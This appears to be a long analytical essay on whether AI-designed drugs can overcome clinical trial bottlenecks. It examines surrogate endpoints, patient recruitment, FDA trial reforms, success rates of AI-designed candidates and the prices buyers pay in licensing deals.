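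Cancer research offers broader evidence that investors prefer short trials. In blood cancers, regulators often accept surrogate endpoints, which are earlier measurements that stand in for outcomes such as survival. Teslo cites a 2015 study by Budish, Roin and Williams that compared these cancers with solid tumours. About 92 per cent of approvals in blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with about half in solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research investment. The study estimated that reaching the market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 per cent, because the company has more time to sell the drug before its patent expires.

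The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of shorter trials, because doctors can follow many blood cancers with a simple blood test, which makes surrogates available but may also make the research easier. The estimated effect of saving a year is therefore a better guide than the full 112 per cent gap. It implies that faster trials would increase demand for candidates, and that cheap designs are likely to attract the most money in diseases where results come quickly.

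Some companies may already have more drug candidates than they can afford to test. In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, recalls offering a promising academic drug to a large company, which replied, "We already have more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute." This is a single story, and Liu's business depends on making trials more efficient, but the reply is what we would expect if trial costs limit demand for candidates.

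### Competition for patients

The number of people with a disease limits how many can join a trial, and a company cannot raise that limit by hiring more staff. Tomašev and colleagues point out that trials often run late or stop early because they cannot recruit or keep enough volunteers. They add that it could be especially hard to find enough people from groups that are already under-represented in trials.

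This competition grew in cancer immunotherapy after the first checkpoint inhibitors, which release a natural brake on immune cells, succeeded in the early 2010s. Companies began thousands of trials of similar drugs and combinations, many of which needed people with the same few cancers. Roughly 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018. If each needed 300 patients for Phase II, they would need 450,000 in total. Norstella cites crowding as one reason success rates have fallen, since companies often drop a drug when a competitor's is earlier or better.

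Tomašev and colleagues expect personalised medicine to make recruitment harder by dividing patients into ever smaller groups. The event formula shows that it can also make recruitment easier, by reducing the number of events a trial needs. Suppose a drug halves risk in one-fifth of patients and does nothing for the rest. In a trial open to everyone, it would cut the average risk by only 10 per cent, and the trial would need about 2,800 events. If a genetic test can identify the patients who benefit, a trial restricted to them would need about 65.

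For that drug, dividing the patients makes the trial far easier. At the earlier event rate, the open trial would have to follow about 84,000 people for three years. The restricted trial would have to test about 12,500 people to find the 2,500 it would follow.

If each of five groups needs its own drug, testing the drugs would require five trials of 2,500 people, whereas one drug that halved everyone's risk would require only one. AI that produces many narrowly targeted drugs could therefore increase the total number of patients needed, even as each trial gets smaller. A rare disease may have too few patients for even one such trial.

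Trials can need fewer participants if they share a comparison group. If four companies test four drugs separately, they need four treatment groups and four comparison groups. A platform trial, which tests several drugs under one set of rules, can use a single comparison group for all four, which cuts the number of participants by 37.5 per cent if the groups are equal in size. The FDA's 2026 reforms include guidance on such trials, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*.

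### Measuring something sooner

A surrogate endpoint can shorten the wait and reduce the number of patients at the same time. In osteoporosis, the obvious candidate is bone mineral density, which doctors have measured with scans since the 1980s. A fracture trial learns little from the many participants who never break a bone, but a scan gives a result for each person. With the same error rates as before, the number of people needed is roughly

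participants = 31.4 ÷ d²

where d is the difference between the two groups' average results, measured in standard deviations. The constant is the same as in the event formula, but it now gives the number of people instead of the number of fractures. Detecting a difference of one-fifth of a standard deviation takes about 785 people. The Institute for Progress estimates that trials using bone density would need 500 to 1,000 people and cost less than $100 million.

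Getting the FDA to accept this measurement took 12 years. Academics started a project called SABRE in 2013. They had to find old trial data scattered among companies, some of which had since merged or sold the drugs, and negotiate access. ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint* reports that they combined 52 trials with 160,000 patients. The project cost about $2 million, less than half a per cent of the cost of one fracture trial. Companies had little reason to pay more, because any competitor could use the result.

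The FDA (2025) accepted the change in hip bone density after 24 months as a substitute for fractures in Phase III trials of women with postmenopausal osteoporosis. The Institute for Progress had cited estimates that such trials might take less than 18 months, but a 24-month measurement rules that out. Fracture trials take two to five years, according to the FDA, so using bone density instead reduces the number of patients needed far more than it shortens the trial. The FDA's decision is also too recent to show whether investors will fund osteoporosis treatments again.

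Like any screen, a surrogate can mislead. Fluoride once looked promising as an osteoporosis treatment because it increased bone density. A large trial in the 1990s then found that it failed to reduce fractures, and later work showed that the denser bone was more brittle. The Institute for Progress regards fluoride as exceptional because, unlike most osteoporosis drugs, it directly alters the chemistry of bone, and argues that today's animal tests would stop such a drug before it reached patients.

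The risk is greater if designers use AI to search for molecules that improve the surrogate, since the highest-scoring molecules may score well only because of flaws in the measure. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns more generally that companies will use faster discovery to argue for smaller, shorter or even no traditional trials, leaving patients to bear risks that the trials would have resolved. Amodei recognises part of the problem and suggests that extending life may depend most on reliable measures of ageing that drug designers cannot game.

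Few other surrogates are close to acceptance. According to the Institute for Progress, only five biological measurements are moving through the FDA programme that approved bone density. The agency can also agree to a surrogate for a single drug, and in July 2025 it allowed Entera Bio to use bone density before it approved the measure for general use. Such private agreements are quicker, but other companies cannot rely on them.

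### Faster first trials

Reformers also want to shorten the first trials in humans. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company then notifies the regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial but does not repeat the scientific review. In the United States, a company needs clearance from both an ethics board and the FDA. Teslo reports that Australian sites can begin dosing patients about twice as fast as American sites, but this estimate comes from informal interviews with industry leaders.

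China is also faster, according to Mikhail, who heads the FDA centre for vaccines and cell therapies. In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, Mikhail says that Phase I trials take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. This compares an American maximum with a single Chinese figure, so the typical gap is probably smaller. Mikhail blames the American delays on slow ethics reviews, contracts and enrolment, and on unclear guidance that leads companies to submit more data than they need.

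BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials* reports that the US health department announced Operation TrialBlazer in June 2026, a set of reforms meant to cut early trial timelines by up to 12 months. The FDA (2026) launched a pilot programme under it on September 15 and took applications until October 30. Each company prepares its trial application with help from a research institution, such as a university hospital. The FDA reviews each part as it arrives instead of waiting for the complete file, so the company can correct problems earlier. The research institution may also start ethics reviews and contracts with hospitals before the FDA decides.

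Wicks (2026) notes in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the pilot mainly concerns the work before the FDA's 30-day review and leaves the review largely unchanged. That is sensible, since the preparation takes far longer. Saving a full 12 months would shorten the usual path from preparation to approval by roughly a tenth. It would also give designers human data a year sooner, which Teslo thinks is the feedback AI models most need.

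Faster Phase I trials would not remove the cost of later trials. If reform brought another 100 drugs into Phase I and Norstella's pass rates stayed the same, 47 would go on to Phase II and about 13 to Phase III. Companies would have to find the patients and money for all these trials to gain about seven approved drugs.

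## How AI-designed drugs have fared in trials

Norstella's pass rates cover all drugs, however they were designed. If AI-designed drugs passed more often, the same 100 first trials would produce more than seven approved drugs, and companies would have a better reason to pay for the later trials. Comparing pass rates requires a rule for which drugs count as AI-designed, and people in the industry disagree even about whether the drug closest to approval does.

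### The disputed label

Zasocitinib is a pill for plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes itchy skin lesions. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals. Nimbus Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, designed the drug with Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, and the Japanese company Takeda later bought the drug. *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, written by Schrödinger's staff and published in Extrapolations, describes its development. The partners chose TYK2 in 2011, when genetic evidence already linked it to immune disease. They had designed one candidate for the enzyme's active site when a rival, Bristol Myers Squibb, published evidence that a different site allowed much more selective drugs, so they started again with that site. Schrödinger's software then calculated how tightly more than 13,000 compounds would bind. The company says measuring this in a laboratory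 would have taken over five years.

Those calculations simulate the physics of atoms, which is different from training a model on data. The abstract of the discovery paper, reproduced in RCSB PDB's *Crystal structure of the TYK2 pseudokinase domain in complex with TAK-279*, credits "computational physics-based predictions" and doesn't mention AI. But Takeda's programme head, Graham Heap, describes the same work as AI-assisted design in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, and BioSpace calls the drug "designed with AI". AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists it as a mix of physics simulation and machine learning. According to the tracker, even Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, would not describe zasocitinib, which the company identified in 2020, as the first AI drug to win approval.

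Rentosertib counts as AI-designed even if AI must find both the target and the molecule, while zasocitinib counts only if help with one step is enough. For the economics of testing, this label matters less than what the software replaced. Nimbus used cheap calculations in place of thousands of laboratory measurements, which is the substitution that Hicks's s measures.

The FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug as of 18 November 2026, when AIAIAI.FYI last checked. The agency is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

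### What 34 results can tell us

Most claims about the success of AI-designed drugs are based on one count by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), who searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* explains that they used a broad definition. Their 75 compounds, which had entered trials since 2015, included vaccines, older drugs for which AI had found a new use, and ordinary compounds aimed at targets that AI had found. Twenty-four had Phase I results, and 21 of those succeeded. Ten had Phase II results, and four of those succeeded.

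The Phase I success rate of 88 per cent is higher than historical estimates of 40 to 65 per cent, and luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If the true rate were 65 per cent, 24 drugs would produce 21 or more successes only about 1 per cent of the time. The Phase II rate is far less certain, because four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Ten ordinary drugs with Norstella's 28 per cent pass rate would do at least as well about 30 per cent of the time. Distinguishing reliably between a true rate of 28 per cent and one of 40 per cent would take roughly 115 Phase II results.

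*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* sets out a common interpretation of the two rates, which is that Phase I mainly tests the molecule while Phase II mainly tests the idea behind it. AI has become good at making molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs, but not yet better at predicting whether blocking a given protein will help patients.

The good Phase I results have other possible explanations. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies apply the AI label inconsistently and that much of the outcome data comes from their own announcements. Companies have more reason to announce successes than failures. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, add that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are rarer. The count by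 Jayatunga and colleagues also does not match each AI-designed drug with a conventional drug against a similar target, as a fair comparison would.

Success rates also depend on how success is defined. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that developers dropped DSP-1181, which the British AI company Exscientia helped to design, after Phase I despite its favourable safety profile. The drug would count as a success if the measure were safety, but not if it were progress to Phase II.

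There seems to be no newer count of the same scope. Later reviews such as *Redefining drug discovery* still repeat the figure of 21 out of 24, although three more years of trials have passed.

### The odds from first trial to market

The consultancy BCG, which worked with Jayatunga's team, estimated that an AI-designed drug entering trials has a 9 to 18 per cent chance of reaching the market, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for other drugs (Santoro, 2026). BCG assumed that Phase III success rates would stay at their historical level, because no AI-designed drugs had results from that phase.

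Norstella's rates allow a similar calculation. The table keeps Norstella's figures for Phase III and approval, and uses Santoro's average trial costs: $4 million for Phase I, $13 million for Phase II and $20 million for Phase III. The last column includes the cost of trials that fail.

| Assumption | Phase I pass rate | Phase II pass rate | First trial to market | Trial spending per approved drug |
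|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norstella's rates | 47% | 28% | 6.7% | $191m |
| AI improves Phase I only | 88% | 28% | 12.4% | $164m |
| AI improves both | 88% | 40% | 17.7% | $126m |

In the second row, the odds of reaching the market nearly double, but spending on trials falls by only about 14 per cent, because the improvement saves only Phase I trials, which are the cheapest. In the third row, spending falls by 34 per cent. Phase III trials often cost far more than $20 million, and at $120 million each, the earlier figure for a trial with 3,000 patients, the savings shrink to about 7 and 17 per cent. Even the optimistic row falls far short of the saving needed in the example with Hicks's formula, where tests had to become about 75 per cent cheaper per success before spending on designs recovered from a 90 per cent fall in their price.

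### The drugs that have gone furthest

Rentosertib is the strongest example of AI choosing both the target and the molecule. Its Phase IIa trial, a small early test in patients, included 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Three groups took different doses and a fourth took a placebo, with 17 or 18 patients in each group. Over 12 weeks, average lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

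A rise is encouraging because the disease normally reduces lung capacity. But the margins of error around the two averages overlap, and the trial was designed mainly to check safety. By the formula used earlier for bone density, a comparison of 35 people can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.95 standard deviations. The Phase III trial has about 320 patients and can detect a difference a third of that size if half of them receive the drug.

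The Phase III trial is running at 47 centres in China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The trial registry lists an estimated date of October 2029 for the main results, about 37 months after the first dose. The design work took 18 months, about half as long.

Zasocitinib has much stronger results. In two Phase III trials, Takeda compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older psoriasis pill sold as Otezla. Medical Dialogues' *Zasocitinib Shows Strong Efficacy in Plaque Psoriasis in Phase 3 trials* gives the share of patients whose skin was clear or almost clear after 16 weeks.

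| Treatment | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | 71.4% | 69.2% |
| Apremilast | 32.1% | 29.7% |
| Placebo | 10.7% | 12.6% |

AJMC (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of the patients who responded still had the benefit at week 60.

Takeda then tested zasocitinib directly against Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb drug that targets the same enzyme. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported in June that zasocitinib had done better, but Takeda had not yet given detailed data. According to pharmaphorum, skin cleared completely in 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib and 14 per cent on Sotyktu.

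This result suggests that Phase II and Phase III test more than the target. Both drugs block TYK2, so the choice of target cannot explain why one worked so much better. Heap offers an explanation in the interview with Dermatology Times. Using blood from healthy volunteers and a model of how the body handles each drug, Takeda estimated that a normal dose of zasocitinib would block 91 per cent of TYK2 activity over a day, compared with 24 per cent for Sotyktu. These are the company's own estimates, and part of the gap may come from the dose that Bristol Myers Squibb chose. Still, they suggest that a better molecule can make a drug more effective as well as safer if the target is already a good one.

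Zasocitinib's large effect did little to shrink its trial programme, although Amodei argues that drugs with large effects need smaller trials. Going by the clear-skin rates alone, about 16 patients would have been enough to distinguish zasocitinib from a placebo, but Takeda's results cover nearly 3,000. The extra patients let the company compare the drug with existing treatments and look for uncommon side effects. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, nine years after choosing the target, and the FDA's decision will come about seven years after that.

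A third drug, GB-0895, is an antibody for severe asthma that patients would inject every six months. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body. The company is running two Phase III trials, each planned to include 786 people. The main results should come in late 2028 or early 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

### Programmes that companies dropped

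Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, uses software to look for useful changes in images of cells. Its lead drug, REC-994, was for a disease in which malformed blood vessels in the brain can bleed. A year-long trial in 62 patients showed hints of benefit. These did not hold up, and the company ended the programme in 2025. *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes a restructuring of the company's pipeline partly to these results. Recursion also discontinued a drug for an inherited tumour disorder and another for preventing a bowel infection, according to *When Innovation Becomes Narrative*.

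Other companies have had similar trouble. BenevolentAI cut 30 per cent of its workforce after its lead drug failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had limited effect. Stopping probably saved money, but good chemistry had already been wasted on a doubtful target.

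In August 2025 Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug, after two patients died in a Phase I trial and the drug appeared to have contributed. The company's software had also helped produce the unusually selective zasocitinib, so designing one safe molecule did not reliably mean that the next would be safe.

Well-publicised failures are weak evidence on whether AI-designed drugs do worse than others. At Norstella's rates, 14 of every 15 drugs that enter trials never reach the market, so 75 ordinary drugs would produce about 70 failures. But the failures of AI-designed drugs do rule out the strongest hopes for AI, that it would already have made failure in trials rare.

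### A new design for each patient

Intismeran, a cancer treatment from Moderna and Merck, is hard to classify as an AI-designed drug. Software examines the mutations in a patient's tumour and picks the ones the immune system is most likely to recognise. Moderna then makes a batch of messenger RNA that trains the patient's immune cells to attack cells carrying those mutations, and doctors give it with Keytruda, an existing cancer drug. Primack and Rychlewski call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI in medicine, though they regard it more as decision-making for individuals than as drug development. The companies have announced that a Phase III trial met its goals of delaying the cancer's return and its spread to distant parts of the body.

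The trial compares patients who receive intismeran and Keytruda with patients who receive Keytruda alone. It can show whether adding intismeran helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from using AI to choose the mutations, because no group receives a treatment targeting mutations chosen another way.

Intismeran needs fewer trials per design than an ordinary drug, which requires its own series of trials. Regulators judge the method of designing and making the treatment, so a single trial can support a new design for every later patient. Demand for designs would then grow with the number of patients treated, and test capacity would no longer limit it. Cheaper designs still might not increase spending on them, since each patient needs only one and Moderna has to manufacture every batch separately.

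### Where better predictions would save the most

A 2026 Perspective on AI in drug development, led by Andreas Bender and published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, calls the evidence of clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". According to co-author Shaywitz, the team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and the chance of success at different stages of development. Raising the chance of clinical success had the greatest effect, especially around Phase II.

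The cost figures in the earlier table give a rough idea of why. With Norstella's rates, raising the Phase II pass rate by ten percentage points would save about $40 million in trial costs per approved drug, compared with $29 million for Phase III and $11 million for Phase I. Phase II has the lowest pass rate, so ten points make a larger proportional difference there, and a drug that fails in Phase II has already used up a Phase I trial. The ranking depends on trial costs, though. If a Phase III trial costs $120 million, ten points would save more in Phase III, about $60 million.

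Most AI work is nevertheless on the much earlier task of finding molecules that bind to a target. The Perspective attributes this to the availability of data. Laboratories have measured binding for huge numbers of molecules, and new measurements are quick, so researchers can check a model's predictions and retrain it. Phase II trials have produced few results to train on, and each new one takes years. Earlier measurements could substitute for those results, but how well they predict them is often unknown. Even the same experiment on the same type of cell can give different results in two laboratories, so pooling more data does not necessarily help.

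The Perspective also objects to the usual practice of judging models by overall accuracy, because two equally accurate models can differ in whether they are better at finding the few compounds worth developing or at rejecting bad ones. A company that can test only a few compounds needs the first kind, while one worried about side effects may need the second. Bender and his co-authors therefore want developers to check whether a model changes a real decision, such as which compound goes forward or which programme stops, and whether the decision turns out better.

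"Limited so far" is a fair description of the published evidence, although several of the Perspective's contributors, including Scannell, had been sceptical for years. The lack of impact on Phase II is also partly due to a lack of Phase II results. Primack and Rychlewski note that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and much of that money went to programmes that could not have finished Phase II by now.

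### More candidates for the same targets

Koller found that about a quarter of drug-target pairings in 2024 involved just 37 targets, which suggests that many of the extra candidates are going to targets that are already crowded. If lower design costs mainly lead to more drugs for targets that already have dozens, the new drugs will compete with the others for trial patients and later for customers.

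Developing another drug for a crowded target can still be worthwhile, as when zasocitinib followed another TYK2 drug and beat it. But the second or third good drug for a target usually adds more benefit than the fiftieth, and each needs its own trials. Koller worries that AI applied to poorly understood biology may mostly produce failures faster. Koller heads a company that uses AI to look for new targets and so has a commercial interest in that view, though the genetic evidence from Minikel and colleagues supports it.

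The drug pipeline nearly doubled in the decade to 2024, but the number of new drugs the FDA approved each year rose by only about a fifth, from 41 in 2014 to 50 in 2024. Comparing single years is an unreliable way to measure a trend, since the agency approved only 22 drugs in 2016 and 59 in 2018. It approved an average of 49 a year from 2020 to 2024, which matches the figure of around 50 in bearablylight's *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*.

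Approvals also lag behind the pipeline. Clinical development takes a median of 8.3 years, so a typical drug approved in 2024 entered trials around 2016, when the pipeline was much smaller. If the newer candidates are as good as the older ones, approvals should rise considerably by the early 2030s. If approvals are still near 50 a year then, the additional candidates will have been worse or lost out to one another.

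### Too early to judge

The same delay makes the absence of approvals weak evidence about whether AI improves success rates. At the median pace, a drug had to enter trials by about mid-2018 to reach the market by the end of 2026. Of the 75 compounds that Jayatunga and colleagues counted, 67 were still in trials in 2023. The lack of approvals so far is compatible both with ordinary success rates, at which the 75 compounds would eventually yield about five approved drugs, and with the improved rates in the earlier table, at which they would yield between nine and 13.

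Of the three drugs furthest along, only zasocitinib will have Phase III results by the end of 2026, and it is the one whose AI label people dispute. Results for GB-0895 and rentosertib should arrive between late 2028 and late 2029. Santoro expects the first real evidence about whether AI-designed drugs work to arrive by the end of 2026, which is too optimistic given these dates.

Phase II takes at most about two years, so many more of those 75 compounds should have Phase II results by now. Long before most of the drugs reach the market, an updated count could settle whether the 40 per cent rate was typical. According to Primack and Rychlewski, the Perspective also notes that many supporters of AI promised much shorter timelines, which makes it harder for them to use long timelines as a defence.

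Better Phase I results would help even if nothing else improved. Fewer volunteers would take drugs that turn out to be unsafe, and companies would need about eight Phase I trials for each approved drug instead of 15. How much patients benefit depends on Phase II. If the industry could run only 47 Phase II trials, it would have to start 100 Phase I trials to fill those places at Norstella's rates, but only 54 at the AI rate. It would save about $185 million by running 46 fewer Phase I trials, but would still end up with about seven approved drugs. To get more, it would have to pay for additional Phase II trials or test better drugs in the ones it has.

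## What buyers pay for drug candidates before they are tested

If a shortage of trials limits how many candidates a drug company can use, the company should pay little for a candidate that nobody has tested in people, and much more for one that has passed a trial. This prediction can be checked because companies announce many of the prices they pay.

### Upfront payments and milestones

Small companies often license their candidates to large ones, which pay for the trials and sell the drug. The buyer makes an upfront payment when it signs the contract. It owes further payments, called milestones, only if the candidate reaches agreed points, such as the start of a Phase II trial, approval or a certain level of sales. It usually pays a royalty on sales as well. The deal value in a press release is normally the upfront payment plus every possible milestone, including those the buyer may never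 owe.

The gene therapy company UniQure signed a deal with Bristol Myers Squibb that newspapers valued at $1 billion. According to STAT, UniQure received $50 million in cash upfront, and 18 months later it was running out of money and laying off about a quarter of its staff.

Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise* reports on 128 company buyouts with at least one milestone due by mid-2025. The sellers had earned $6.5 billion in milestone payments and missed out on $27.4 billion, so buyers paid about 19 cents of each dollar that fell due. The rate is probably lower for very early candidates, since many of their largest milestones depend on approval and sales.

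### The Isomorphic and Insilico deals

Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced its first two partnerships in January 2024. Both buyers were paying for molecules that Isomorphic had yet to design. Eli Lilly hired it to find small molecules for several targets (Isomorphic Labs, 2024). Novartis chose three targets and also agreed to pay some research costs, according to Goodwin's *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis* (2024).

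Insilico's March 2026 deal with Lilly differs because it includes an exclusive licence to oral drugs already in preclinical development (laboratory and animal tests). Bloomberg's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026) gives the payments.

| Deal | Upfront | Maximum later payments | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilly and Isomorphic | $45m | $1.7bn | 2.6% |
| Novartis and Isomorphic | $37.5m | $1.2bn | 3.0% |
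| Lilly and Insilico | $115m | $2.6bn | 4.2% |

If Lilly eventually paid 19 per cent of Isomorphic's milestones, the upfront payment would be about an eighth of what Isomorphic received, instead of the fortieth it would be if Lilly paid them all. Dubach's *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* puts Isomorphic's ratio of promised money to cash at 50 to 1, but it divides the value of three partnerships by the cash from two. For the two deals in the table, the ratio is between 30 and 40 to 1.

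### Are these terms unusual?

Buyers normally paid a small share of a deal's value upfront even before AI companies began selling designs. J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026) puts upfront cash at 13 per cent of the value of all licensing deals in 2019, 7 per cent in 2023 to 2025 and 6 per cent in the first half of 2026. These figures include drugs in late trials, for which buyers pay a larger share upfront.

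Early cancer drugs are a closer comparison. In large companies' deals from 2024 to mid-2026, the median upfront payment for discovery-stage cancer research was $51 million and the median total was $1.0 billion, which suggests that buyers paid about 5 per cent upfront. For preclinical cancer drugs, the medians were $45 million and $540 million, which suggests about 8 per cent. The upfront shares in the Isomorphic and Insilico deals are roughly half as large.

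But the upfront cash payments were not small. The median for discovery-stage work in 2024 was $42 million, and one of Isomorphic's two payments was above that and the other below. Insilico's was nearly three times the 2026 median for a preclinical deal, although its deal covers several drugs. The upfront shares are low mainly because the promised milestones are so large.

Older AI deals are stronger evidence that buyers are cautious. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development* counts at least 55 AI partnerships that the 20 largest drug companies signed within five years, for more than $770 million upfront and $38 billion in possible milestones, which makes the upfront share 2 per cent. These upfront payments average about $150 million a year, compared with $9 billion to $19 billion a year for all drug partnerships from 2018 to 2025 (Nature Biotechnology, 2026).

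PwC's *M&A trends in AI for drug discovery* found that milestone payments made up more than 90 per cent of the value in half of AI partnerships, and called this atypical. J.P. Morgan's figures show that payments after signing made up more than 90 per cent of all licensing value from 2021 onwards, but a few huge deals dominate that total, and a typical deal may pay a larger share at signing. STAT's analysis of nearly 700 earlier deals found that upfront payments averaged 14 per cent of a deal's value.

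### Why buyers prefer to pay later

A buyer and seller who disagree about a drug's chances can still make a deal if most of the price depends on the result. Suppose a successful drug would be worth $1 billion to a large company but only $400 million to its owner, a small company with no sales force. The owner thinks the chance of success is 20 per cent, so it wants at least $80 million. The large company thinks the chance is 5 per cent, so it will pay at most $50 million.

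No single cash price suits both the owner and the buyer. But if the buyer offers $20 million now and $400 million on success, the owner values the offer at $100 million while the buyer expects it to cost $40 million. The upfront share is then 4.8 per cent, close to that of an ordinary discovery deal, even though AI plays no part in the example. LifeSciVC's *Hitting The Milestones* (2016) describes milestones in company buyouts as a way to bridge this kind of gap.

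The owner also usually knows more than the buyer about the drug's weaknesses, so a buyer may reasonably be suspicious of an owner who insists on cash upfront. Milestone payments protect the buyer if the suspicion is right, and they divide the risk of failure between the two companies.

AI makes the disagreement harder to settle, because a buyer has to judge the software as well as the molecule. PwC notes that the real test of a design program is whether its drugs reach the market faster or more often, which takes years to find out. Buyers could try the program on their own data, but many are reluctant to share data that might train a competitor's model. This uncertainty can explain a lower upfront share than usual even if the buyer has plenty of test capacity. PwC separately mentions that a drug company can develop only a limited number of molecules, so it may be unable to use everything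 a good design company could supply.

Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced that Novartis had returned after a year for up to three more research programmes. Novartis evidently liked what it saw before any trial had begun, but the financial terms stayed the same.

### How the price rises with testing

The table gives J.P. Morgan's median prices for deals in which the buyer is a large drug company. The company prices cover 2021 to mid-2026. The last column shows the price of a company with an approved drug multiplied by the chance of approval at each earlier stage, based on Norstella's pass rates.

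| Stage of the leading drug | Licence, upfront, 2025 | Licence, upfront, first half of 2026 | Whole company, upfront | Company price implied by the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | $45m | $62m | $226m | – |
| Preclinical | $75m | $40m | $314m | – |
| Phase I | $125m | $180m | $1.0bn | $0.5bn |
| Phase II | $180m | $363m | $1.9bn | $1.0bn |
| Phase III | $240m | $700m | $3.7bn | $3.7bn |
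| Approved | – | – | $7.3bn | $7.3bn |

Buyers pay about 23 times as much for a company with an approved drug as for a preclinical one. *Value drivers of development stage biopharma companies* found a similar, 28-fold rise in an older set of acquisitions, from $88 million to $2.5 billion. Prices within each stage varied so much that only the increases into Phase I and from Phase II to Phase III were statistically significant.

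Buyers pay about twice as much for companies with drugs in Phase I or Phase II as the average odds of success imply, and subtracting the cost of the remaining trials would widen the gap. Buyers choose the more promising companies and often wait for encouraging results, so a "Phase II" drug may already have been through much of Phase II. The companies also own other drugs and cash. Their prices are therefore not evidence that buyers undervalue candidates with some evidence from human trials.

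A drug's owner can sell it before or after the first trial. At the 2026 medians, a preclinical drug sells for $40 million upfront. A Phase I trial costs about $4 million on Santoro's figures, and 47 per cent of drugs pass. If those that pass sell for $180 million, waiting is worth about $81 million on average after paying for the trial. At the 2025 medians, waiting is worth $55 million, less than the $75 million from selling at once. The 2026 figures come from few deals, so the apparent advantage of testing first could disappear in another year.

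Selling an untested candidate can still be very profitable. Santoro reports Insilico's claim that it took one programme from target to candidate for about $2.6 million, a small fraction of either year's preclinical median. That figure excludes abandoned programmes and the cost of the software, and many candidates never find a buyer. But the gap suggests that buyers pay for a chosen, patented molecule and the evidence behind it, and that the cost of generating designs has little effect on the price.

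Earlier falls in the cost of chemistry did not make early-stage drug candidates cheap. Edwards examined about 5,500 partnerships signed since 1998 in *You Had Me at "Hello"* and found that average upfront payments for discovery and preclinical work rose at least tenfold over two decades. The recent surge in AI designs has not produced an obvious glut either. Large companies signed 84 discovery-stage deals in 2024, 71 in 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, while the median upfront payment rose.

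Buyers also acquire whole companies that have no clinical results, though they pay less for them. According to BioPharma Dive, about half of the private companies bought in the first half of 2026 were in Phase I or earlier.

### Candidates from China

Chinese companies have become a second large source of new candidates, and J.P. Morgan's *Q4 2025 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2025) says low development costs are part of their appeal. If a shortage of trials kept demand low, the extra supply from China should have lowered prices. J.P. Morgan's later report tracks large companies' licensing deals that pay at least $50 million upfront.

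| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Chinese companies | 2 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 10 |
| Total upfront | $0.35bn | $0.96bn | $3.3bn | $5.1bn | $4.4bn |
| Average upfront per deal | $175m | $106m | $300m | $268m | $440m |
| Chinese share of all such deals | 5% | 20% | 27% | 39% | 42% |

Both the number of deals and the average payment rose. In the first half of 2026, non-Chinese deals above the $50 million minimum averaged about $150 million upfront, a third of the Chinese average. A few very large deals covering several drugs raise the Chinese average, and because the minimum excludes smaller deals, these figures would not show a fall in the price of ordinary candidates. Still, demand for the best candidates has clearly kept up with a large increase in supply.

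Buyers are very selective. PharmaSource's *China Biopharma Out-Licensing Surges to Record $137.7B in 2025* reports that the investment firm MPM BioImpact has a team in Singapore evaluating thousands of Chinese candidates. The $137.7 billion in the title includes milestone payments that buyers may never make. Xinhua's *Value of China's innovative drug out-licensing deals hit new high in H1* (2026) gives a total above $100 billion for the first half of 2026.

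Chinese companies can supply both molecules and early human data, so it is hard to tell which of the two these buyers want. Phase I trials are quicker in China than in the United States, so a Chinese company can offer a cheap molecule that already has human results. J.P. Morgan describes China as a source of clinical assets, meaning drugs already in human trials.

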